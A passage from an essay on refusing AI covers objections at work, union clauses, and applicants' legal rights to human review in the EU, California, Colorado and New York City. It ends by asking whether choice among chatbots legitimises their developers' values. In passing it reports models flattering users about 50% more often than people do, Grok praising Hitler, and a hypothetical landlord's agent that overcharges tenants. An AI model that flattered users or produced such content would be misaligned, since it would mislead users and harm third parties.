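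A professional duty gives an employee a different kind of reason to refuse, because the duty is owed to someone else. In a 2024 opinion, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to obtain a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. Under the association's model rules, a junior lawyer remains responsible for misconduct even when a partner ordered it. So if a partner tells a junior to paste a client's file into such a tool without consent, the junior has a duty to refuse. A general dislike of AI does not create such a duty. The association also raised the possibility that lawyers might one day need AI to do some tasks competently, in which case they would have a professional duty to use it.

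Workers can also refuse to let AI monitor them. A remote employee of Sutherland Healthcare Solutions has sued in New Jersey, alleging that the company fired her for objecting to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. According to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus.

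### What unions and works councils have won

Durman's exemption covers only Durman, but in 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a whole profession the right to refuse AI, after a 148-day strike. Under its agreement with the Hollywood studios, a company could not require a writer to use AI software such as ChatGPT for writing, though a writer could choose to use it with the company's consent. Writers could refuse without citing a religious belief or losing their jobs. The agreement also bound the major studios together, so none had to worry that a competitor would gain by insisting on AI. A clause like this is the most direct remedy for Irena's problem, which arose because ten employers decided separately.

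Few workers could win such a clause, because only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union and few employers depend on their staff as visibly as the studios depended on writers.

Most unions have settled for notice and negotiation. Video-game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, ratified a contract in 2025 that requires the company to tell the union when AI may affect their work and to bargain over the effects if asked. Journalists at Politico had negotiated 60 days' notice of technology that would materially change their jobs, along with human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024, Politico published AI-generated live summaries of political events. The union went to arbitration, and in late 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement. These clauses don't let an individual journalist or tester refuse to use AI, but they let staff demand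 an explanation, which Anderson says most workers lack the standing to do.

In Germany staff can elect a works council, which represents all employees whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A German company that wanted to count each employee's queries, as MedTech Corp did, would almost certainly have to negotiate first.

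The council has less say over AI itself. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from allowing ChatGPT. Staff used it voluntarily through their own accounts, which the employer could not see into, and the judges held that rules on how to do the work were for the employer to decide. An employer that ordered its staff to use AI but kept no record of whether they did might therefore not need the council's agreement on those grounds. A council may also accept a rule that a minority of the staff strongly objects to, so an employee with Durman's convictions would still need an exemption of his own.

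## Job applicants and the right to ask for a human decision

An employee who objects to AI at work can ask for an exemption or turn to a union or works council. A job applicant has no contract and nobody to represent them, and may not know that the employer uses AI. When an employer scores applications with software, an applicant's only sure way to avoid being scored is to withdraw.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys showing that the share of American organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Hiring is the most common use. In a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, more than 90% of those with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants. Losing one vacancy is not a harm extreme enough to invalidate consent on Simmons's account,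 but an applicant who avoided every employer that filters this way would have far fewer places to apply to. An employer therefore can't treat an application as agreement to the software, because the applicant may only want the job.

Lawmakers have tried to let job applicants refuse the software without giving up their applications. They have done this through opt-outs, where a person reads the application from the start, and appeals, where a person reconsiders it after a rejection. Wang and colleagues class the opt-out as exit and the appeal as voice, in Hirschman's terms.

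### What the law gives applicants

In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One of its five principles was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human where appropriate, and to reach someone who could quickly fix problems. The Blueprint was guidance and created no legal rights. It is now mainly of historical interest, and American applicants' specific rights against hiring software come from states and cities.

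The EU's right is older and comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, the data protection law that has applied since 25 May 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Regulators doubt that people seeking work can agree freely, so employers mostly have to rely on the contract exception. Official guidance accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The applicant may then demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision, so in practice the right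 can become a way to appeal an automated decision instead of a way to avoid one.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The same guidance says that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside the article, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same could apply to a company that sells candidate scores to employers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The change would make automatic rejection easier to justify, although applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

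California's rules on automated decision technology take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only when the software decides without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A covered business must tell people beforehand how the software works, how to opt out, and how decisions will be made about those who opt out. It must also offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, and may not retaliate against people who use their rights.

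An exception removes much of this protection for job applicants. A business need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the software in hiring or admission decisions solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and if the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Most hiring software is sold to assess that ability. The employer is the first to judge whether its software works, and an applicant who thinks it doesn't has little evidence to go by.

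Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, and in 2025 the state postponed it to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

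Under the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer must give notice before using software that materially influences a hiring decision. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act gives nobody a right to refuse the software beforehand, and applicants cannot sue under it because only the attorney general can enforce it.

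The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiter's newsletter, explains that an employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review, without AI assistance, within 45. If a hiring manager has seen a candidate's score, the rules presume it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager independently studied other substantial information and had the time and authority to disagree.

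The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but applicants may have to wait longer to benefit. As of early December the rules were not yet final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the act exempts many industries and that people can obtain human review only in some cases.

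Since 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use hiring software to commission a bias audit and publish a notice explaining how to request an alternative process. But Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules do not oblige employers to provide that alternative, so an applicant can follow the instructions and still not get it.

| Law | A person from the start? | A person after a rejection? |
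|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Yes, if the software would decide alone and no exception applies | Yes, if the software decided alone under the contract or consent exception |
| California, from January 2027 | Only if the employer chooses this over an appeal, and the hiring exception does not apply | Only if the employer chooses this over an opt-out, and the hiring exception does not apply |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
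| New York City | The applicant may ask and the employer may refuse | No |

### What applicants say they want

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how much applicants value these routes. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, an online research panel, showed each one eight pairs of hiring systems, and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in six features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen.

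| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, a human decides (instead of AI alone) | +28.7 points |
| AI screens first, a human decides (instead of AI alone) | +25.7 points |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 points |
| Human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 points |
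| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | +28.5 points |

Respondents valued an opt-out about twice as much as an audit, somewhat less than an appeal, and less than half as much as having a person decide in the first place. Human involvement mattered to them about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

The opt-out was worth about the same whether or not a human was already involved, with a difference of 0.03 points. The researchers had expected it to be worth more with a human involved, because someone could then act on the request. It could also have been worth less, since a person who already has a human judge seems to need it less. Appeals were worth 2.5 points more with a human involved, but that result disappeared under a different statistical model. Respondents may have wanted an option they could use themselves whoever made the decision, though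 the experiment can't show why.

The opt-out also did not become more valuable as the software made more mistakes. Its effect changed by less than three points between systems that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and systems that wrongly rejected 30%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people value such procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. They also mention the possibility that applicants expect an appeal to work badly wherever the software does.

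These choices were all hypothetical. The opt-out offered to respondents was free and immediate and carried no stigma, so real applicants might value a real opt-out less. Respondents also had to pick one of the two systems, which is perhaps close to the position of someone who needs work.

The survey also asked respondents whether AI hiring is legitimate and whether they intended to apply to employers that use it. On a five-point scale, legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still meant to apply. This group is small because most people's answers to the two questions were similar, but an employer that judges satisfaction by the number of applications would wrongly count these people as satisfied.

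### Refusal and exclusion

Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people in 2024 about looking for work. Several had decided to avoid AI. One woman did not use it for her applications because she hoped employers would not use it to screen her. She feared that software would reject every applicant who said they don't drive, but a person might call her for an interview anyway.

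Imteyaz and colleagues call this strategic refusal and regard it as a way of keeping control. But the woman could decide only whether to use AI herself. The employer's software would score her application whether or not a chatbot had helped to write it. Another participant, who also avoided AI, noticed that job sites had been using algorithms to match him with vacancies all along, and that he had never chosen this.

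Participants who avoided the software mostly did so through people they knew. One found a job through an informational interview, and another preferred recommendations from friends. These routes work for applicants with good contacts, but for others, avoiding the online system may mean not applying.

Employers may also find it hard to tell who has refused AI and who has been shut out by it. Imteyaz and colleagues write that refusal among blind applicants is "often entangled with exclusion", because they may reject tools that never fully worked for them. They cite a finding that only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers can complete job applications without help. Suppose an employer offers a video interview scored by AI and 30 blind applicants ask for a phone call instead. Some may object to the scoring, while others may be unable to use the video page with a screen reader, but the employer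 would record 30 opt-outs either way. The researchers suggest treating a high opt-out rate as a sign that the system is inaccessible, which is better than treating it as a measure of opinion.

The study's seventeen participants, all comfortable with digital tools, cannot represent all blind applicants, and they were often guessing about how employers had used AI. American disability law already entitles blind applicants to reasonable changes in an application process, which could include a human interviewer. But to get these changes, they usually have to disclose a disability to someone who has not yet decided whether to hire them.

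### What makes a human route real

Suppose an insurer advertises one job for a claims assistant and receives 800 applications. Software scores them overnight, and a recruiter invites the ten highest scorers to interviews the following week. Forty applicants have ticked a box asking for a person to read their application instead. Reading all forty at five minutes each would take the recruiter three hours and twenty minutes.

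If the recruiter reads these applications before sending the invitations, Leila has the same chance as anyone else of being noticed. If the recruiter reads them a month later, the insurer has probably filled the post, and Leila has missed out on the job because she ticked the box, even if her application was the best. An appeal can also come too late. Under Colorado's timetable, an employer could take 30 days to explain a rejection and another 45 to complete a review, so Leila might wait two and a half months for an answer. The act doesn't require the employer to keep the vacancy open in the meantime.

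Leila also needs to be able to ask without harming her chances. California forbids retaliation, but a recruiter may draw conclusions from an opt-out without meaning to punish anyone. If people with gaps in their employment are more likely to avoid the software, a recruiter who sees a separate pile of opt-outs may assume everyone in it has something to hide. The insurer could prevent this by mixing Leila's application with those the software has passed, without marking it. A ban on retaliation is much harder to enforce, because a rejected applicant can rarely prove why the recruiter chose someone else.

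Finally, the person who reads the application needs the power to act on it. A recruiter who can only check whether the software received all the documents cannot help Leila. Colorado's definition requires the reviewer to be trained, to consider the primary evidence, to have authority to override the decision and not to default to the software's output. The last requirement matters because, as Wang and colleagues note, reviewers can defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check. The insurer could reduce this risk by having the recruiter read Leila's application before seeing her score.

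Colorado's rules apply only where software has real influence on the decision, and California's only where software decides alone. An employer whose managers independently assess every candidate therefore owes nobody a separate review. This is reasonable, since those candidates already get a human decision, but it gives employers a reason to exaggerate human involvement. Colorado's presumption addresses this by making the employer produce evidence of that involvement.

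There seem to be no published figures on how often applicants ask for a human decision under any of these laws, and many may never learn that they can. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in New York City for a 2024 study and found that 18 had posted bias audits and 13 had posted the required notices. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but an applicant cannot tell which.

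The best evidence on what people do with a real choice comes from a field experiment that Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran in 2025 with 70,000 applicants at a recruitment firm. Some applicants could choose between an interview with a human recruiter and one with an AI voice agent, and 78% of them chose the AI. Human recruiters still evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, so the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding better than it first appears to.

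### Choosing without the means to choose well

Even if Leila's route is fast and safe and leads to someone with authority, she still has to decide whether to take it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can leave people with what looks like a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to make it.

Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they make a life-changing and often irreversible decision themselves, aware of the alternatives they are giving up. They convert when someone coerces them into a new outlook, and they drift when inertia or procedure carries them into a future they never decided on. Ji claims that AI systems can push people towards converting or drifting while they still appear to be opting. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot convinced a poetry-writing security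 guard in Guangdong that he had a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan, and he prepared for a meeting that never took place.

Ji writes mostly about careers and vocations, which are much bigger decisions than ticking a box on a job application, but part of the argument still applies. Leila does not know how often the software wrongly rejects people like her, or whether the recruiter does any better. Respondents in the conjoint experiment knew the software's error rate but were not told how accurate the human alternative was. They also valued "AI screens first, a human decides" almost as highly as "AI suggests, a human decides", although in the screening version no human sees the applications that the software rejects. Some may have expected to pass the screening, and others may have been reassured just by the mention of a human, which is the kind of appearance that worries Ji.

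But AI has not made Leila less able to choose. She lacks information, and applicants never knew recruiters' error rates before AI either. Her problem is more simply described as that of Colburn's bank manager, who does not know that the robber's gun is empty. An employer could largely solve Leila's problem by publishing how long each route takes and how many applicants get an interview through it.

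Ji's stronger claim fits better at an earlier stage, when people decide what to apply for. In the study by Imteyaz and colleagues, a job site kept suggesting nursing posts to a woman with a degree in social work. Another participant kept receiving suggestions for jobs that a blind person could not do. Someone who follows such suggestions for years could drift into an occupation without choosing it. There is little evidence of how often this happens, and these two participants noticed the mistakes. Others used AI to find out which words in an advertisement mattered, which made applying easier for them.

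The argument also has a weakness that is hard to fix. Ji allows that people can be under the illusion without feeling any pressure, so an applicant's contentment is no evidence that they are free of it. An official who took this too far could call any choice they disliked an illusion. A fairer test is to give people the missing information and see whether they choose differently. If Leila learns that the recruiter's reading takes three weeks longer and still ticks the box, there is no good reason to call her choice an illusion.

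Ji's practical proposals, which do not depend on detecting illusions, include lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and second chances for people a system has misdirected. Colorado already requires employers to keep records of covered decisions for three years. With these records, someone who has received many unexplained rejections could perhaps find out that a wrong date in a database was the cause.

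### Whether a human would decide better

An employer might reply that Leila would be worse off with a human, because recruiters are slow, tired and prejudiced. There is plenty of evidence of prejudice. For a 2022 study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than equally qualified applicants with distinctively white names. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by people, and more of them were still in the job after a month.

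Software can be biased too. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research in which AI screeners marked down résumés that mentioned disability-related achievements. But an employer can test software on thousands of cases and correct it, which is difficult to do with a recruiter's intuition. If the choice were between software alone and recruiters alone, good software might well treat applicants better on average.

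The average error rate doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed among applicants. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about six in a million. Now suppose all ten buy the same software, which wrongly rejects only 10% and judges each application the same way every time. The software makes a third as many mistakes, but all ten employers reject the same one in ten qualified applicants.

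Actual cases lie between these extremes, because recruiters share prejudices and employers configure the same software differently. But the problem is real. Derek Mobley, an American applicant, sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, alleging that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies discriminating. For someone in his position, a human reader is valuable even if they make more mistakes than the software, because they make different ones.

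Speed is a more serious problem for the employer. Reading forty applications takes the insurer's recruiter an afternoon, but reading all 800 would take nearly 67 hours for a single post. If every applicant opted out, all of them would wait longer, and some would rather have a quick decision than one made by a person. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

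This cost is a reason to limit human review, but not to abolish it. The insurer could let each applicant request one human reading a year, or have a recruiter read a random sample of the applications that the software rejects. A random sample would reach people who did not know they could ask, and the insurer would learn what its software gets wrong. If the software was rejecting everyone who doesn't drive, a recruiter who read a few dozen rejected applications for a desk job would probably notice.

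## Choosing between AI models: whether it makes their values legitimate

Leila could not choose the software that scored her application, but she can choose which chatbot helps her write the next one. Several companies offer chatbots, which differ in what they refuse, how they handle politics and how readily they flatter. These differences come partly from the developers' decisions about values, such as how to weigh honesty against kindness when a user shows the chatbot a bad poem. Voters have had almost no part in those decisions. The companies can reply that anyone who dislikes a model's values is free to use another.

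### How a developer sets a model's values

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. At that stage it can continue a sermon or a racist pamphlet. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant by rewarding some answers and discouraging others, so somebody has to decide which answers are better. Several developers now publish their views on what makes an answer better.

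OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes its hard rules from its defaults. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults apply when nobody has asked for anything else. For example, a user can have ChatGPT mock them for fun, despite a default against abuse. Users can change the model's tone just by writing differently, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed.

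Even the defaults reflect positions on moral questions. In one of the document's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and counts an answer that first raises ethical questions as a violation, but many doctors would prefer that answer.

Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment, and some comments have led to revisions. The document describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, usually up to three months ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully behave this way, because training can lag behind the text, teach something unintended or miss unusual situations.

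Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution and writes it mainly for its model, Claude, which helps produce and rank the training examples. Anthropic relies more on cultivating the model's judgement and less on fixed rules.

### The case for leaving values to the market

Users can switch AI models much more easily than Hume's peasant could emigrate, since he would have had to learn a language and find a livelihood abroad. Opening an account with a rival company takes a few minutes and often costs nothing, and many people use two or three chatbots. Someone who distrusts all the companies can download and adapt an open model, whose parameters the developer has published.

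Competition also gives developers a reason to care about their models' values. Even without regulation, a company whose model lectures or lies to its customers can expect to lose some of them. There is some evidence that people choose models on such grounds. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI agreed to supply models for the US military's classified networks. Within days, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and OpenAI amended its contract.

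Above all, a market can serve people who disagree. A conservative Catholic and a secular feminist will not settle their differences over abortion or the family, and a single set of values for all models, even one chosen by majority vote, would leave somebody with an assistant that treats their convictions as mistakes. With several models, each can choose one without having to persuade the other. Developers already take different approaches. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, point out that Google lets businesses adjust its filters for hate speech and sexual content, while xAI emphasises user control within legal and safety limits. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, adds that published documents help users choose, especially if there are many approaches. Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking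 for himself.

If users can easily leave, the developer has little power over them and so has less to justify. A café that serves weak coffee is in a similar position, because its customers can go elsewhere. This argument does not depend on every user having consented.

### How much there is to choose from

Training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies can do it. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had about 88% of the market for models that businesses build into their own products. Open models give people more choice, but large ones need expensive hardware, so most people who use them depend on another company to run them.

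A small number of suppliers need not be a problem if their models differ on the values their customers disagree about. The evidence that they do is mixed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models from four American developers more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and commercial success. The models' answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases, which supports the market argument. But the researchers designed the requests to be difficult, and most people rarely make such requests.

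Models can give very similar answers to more open requests. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river, and most of the rest described it as a weaver. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to political questions. On many questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models, including those of xAI, whose owner Elon Musk had promised an alternative. An American conservative who switched between companies in 2025 would have found less variety than the number of brands suggests.

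Some of this similarity is welcome, since no model should help people make nerve gas. The rest probably comes from developers training their models on much the same text and asking similar people to rate the answers. Competition alone does not remove either cause.

Competition also does not reliably punish bad values. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after the company had changed its instructions, and less than a week later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Users may even prefer models that flatter them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who received flattering answers about a quarrel became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, but they also rated those answers more highly and were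 more inclined to use the model again. A company that competes for these users has a reason to flatter them, even when this harms the other people in their quarrels, who are not its customers.

### Whether users know what they are choosing

Reading the published documents could make users like Hume's foreign settler, who knew a country's laws before choosing it, but the documents are long and few users are likely to read them. They also describe what a developer intends, which only partly predicts what its model does. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept in *Claude's Constitution* that relying on judgement instead of rules sacrifices some predictability and transparency. A reader will learn from it that Claude should be honest, but often not what Claude will say about a particular dispute.

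Publishing a model's intended values is still much better than keeping them secret. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution as a real contribution to accountability, though it adds that the transparency could have been more meaningful. Most people judge a newspaper by reading it rather than its charter, and after a month with a chatbot a user will know whether it flatters them. But experience is a poor guide to rarer matters. Someone who asks about a disputed election once a year has little to compare the answer with and cannot see what the model left out.

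A model can also change after the user has chosen it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the style or tone of ChatGPT's Instant models between January and May 2026. According to the notes, a router also moves conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model, and ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. Frequent changes make it harder to choose a model, just as monthly changes to the law would have made it harder for Hume's settler to choose a country.

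### The #Keep4o protest

On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed the 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o that appeared on X between 6 and 14 August, which came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and agreed on ten themes. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical purposes. One user who ran a creative business called GPT-4o a partner and its sudden loss a huge blow.

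Lai also tested what turned private disappointment into a claim about rights, using software to search the posts for words about losing a choice and for words about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the harshest words, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%. Talk of grief or betrayal was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai treats the link as an association, not a cause, and 31 posts is a very small group. The link is also less surprising than it looks, since a person who complains that a company took away their choice is already close to claiming a right to it.

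In Lai's account, users turned to voice because exit was not a realistic option. ChatGPT was central to their work or study, which made leaving impractical. Many also saw their companion as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one person wrote about the persona they talked to. For that user, another company's chatbot could not have been Rui. Lai found few posts about switching to a competitor and many demanding that OpenAI reverse its decision.

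The sample may exaggerate this, because people who quietly moved to a rival had no reason to post under a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep the model. In one post that Lai reproduces, the user considers getting used to Gemini. The study therefore shows why some people stayed and protested, but not how many were unable to leave.

The market argument works only if models are different enough to suit people who disagree and similar enough that a user can easily replace one with another. These requirements are in tension. The more distinctive a model is, the more its admirers lose when the company withdraws it, as happened with GPT-4o, which no competitor sold.

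The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, after finding that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI may have had good reasons to move people away from the model. In October 2025 it had added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so an adult who wants a companion that talks this way cannot override it in ChatGPT. The rule may well protect lonely people, but OpenAI cannot justify it to them by saying that they chose it.

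### People who did not choose the model

Users can stop using an AI model, but many people are affected by models that someone else uses. Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and wants her deposit back. Her landlord uses an AI agent to inspect the photographs, calculate deductions for cleaning and answer her emails. The tenant can use any chatbot to write her replies, but she can't choose the landlord's agent, and cancelling her own subscription wouldn't affect it.

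The published documents give people in Nadia's position only partial recognition. Askell and colleagues use the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, such as users and the businesses that build on it. Claude should consider the interests of third parties in a conversation but not take instructions from them. If the landlord's agent runs on such a model, Nadia can expect some consideration. How much depends on a text that Anthropic wrote and on instructions from the landlord, whose interests are opposed to hers.

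Tenants don't choose their landlord's AI model, but they have never chosen their landlord's lawyer either. A lawyer with an unpleasant idea of fairness can make a tenant's life difficult, and we don't ask the tenant to approve the lawyer's values. But lawyers answer to professional rules that their clients can't waive, and each has a limited number of clients. If 20,000 landlords use agents built on the same model, and the model tends to charge tenants for cleaning whenever a photograph is unclear, that tendency works much like a housing policy, though no legislature has voted for it and the developer may not know it exists.

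More variety among models would not solve this. If landlords could choose between a model that is generous in doubtful cases and one that is strict, many would choose the strict one, which would make things worse for Nadia.

### When refusing to deal with someone's AI works

Nadia's only remaining exit is to refuse to deal with the agent. Ao and Wu use a model from game theory to study what such refusals achieve. Two strangers meet once, and each either cooperates or defects, meaning they take advantage of the other. Each receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the other S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, and in Ao and Wu's example they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

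Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra satisfaction b from cooperating with someone who also cooperates. With b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by defecting against a cooperator, so they want to cooperate if the other person is likely to. But nobody can tell which type the other person is. With these numbers, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. Below that, everyone defects and receives 1.

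Now each person acts through an AI that the other can identify. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one lets its user decide. Using a moral AI commits a person to cooperating, so other conditional cooperators cooperate in return. Selfish people keep the unconstrained kind and exploit those who use moral AI. If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, 70% of them adopt moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.31 on average, without counting the extra satisfaction, and selfish people earn 2.12. Both groups do better than before, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards one in six, and by then nobody has a reason to use moral AI.

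Proposition 5 adds a right to refuse. After seeing the other person's AI, each person can accept or decline. If either declines, both receive a fallback payoff o, which is Nadia's outside option. This payoff is between the payoffs for being exploited and for cooperating (S < o < R). People who decline cannot look for a new partner.

The proposition has three parts. First, in one equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Even selfish people comply, because with an unconstrained AI they would receive only the fallback. Everyone earns 3, so the share of cooperators no longer falls. Second, conditional cooperators never earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, since a selfish person can copy whatever a cooperator does and defect whenever possible. Third, in some other equilibria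 selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators, even though everyone has the right to refuse.

The table shows what happens when 40% of people are conditional cooperators and the fallback is 0.5.

| Situation | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 |
| Moral AI, no right to refuse | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| Right to refuse, and everyone declines unconstrained AI | 3 | 3 |
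| Right to refuse, but people accept anyway | 1.31 | 2.12 |

In the last row, a person with a moral AI who meets an unconstrained AI knows there is a one-in-six chance of facing another conditional cooperator. Cooperation with that person would be worth 6, so accepting is worth 1 on average, while declining is worth only 0.5. Each cooperator therefore accepts, and selfish people go on exploiting them.

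Refusal can also fail even when cooperators use it. If only 10% of the population are conditional cooperators, there is an equilibrium in which they decline every unconstrained AI while selfish people deal with one another. Most cooperators then meet only people they refuse, and cooperators earn 0.75 on average, compared with 0.95 for selfish people. Even with a better fallback of 2, equilibria that favour selfish people exist whenever more than a third of the population are conditional cooperators.

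The third and fourth rows of the table have the same rights and payoffs and differ only in what people expect of each other. If every tenant refused to deal with agents that could cheat them, landlords would soon use other agents. But if Nadia refuses alone, the landlord may keep the deposit until she goes to court. A single publisher that leaves Google's AI answers has the same problem.

The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that people come in two types and deal with each other only once. Real people are more varied, and most landlords and tenants have repeated dealings. The model also assumes at first that everyone can see how the other side's AI is constrained. Ao and Wu mention a standard that requires agents to present a card with their identity and provider, but the card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do. When people only sometimes recognise the other side's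 AI, moral AI becomes less appealing. The largest gap here is that everybody in the model agrees on what cooperation is. Nadia and her landlord may both want an honest agent and still disagree about whether a scuffed wall counts as damage.

### Fair procedures and proper authority

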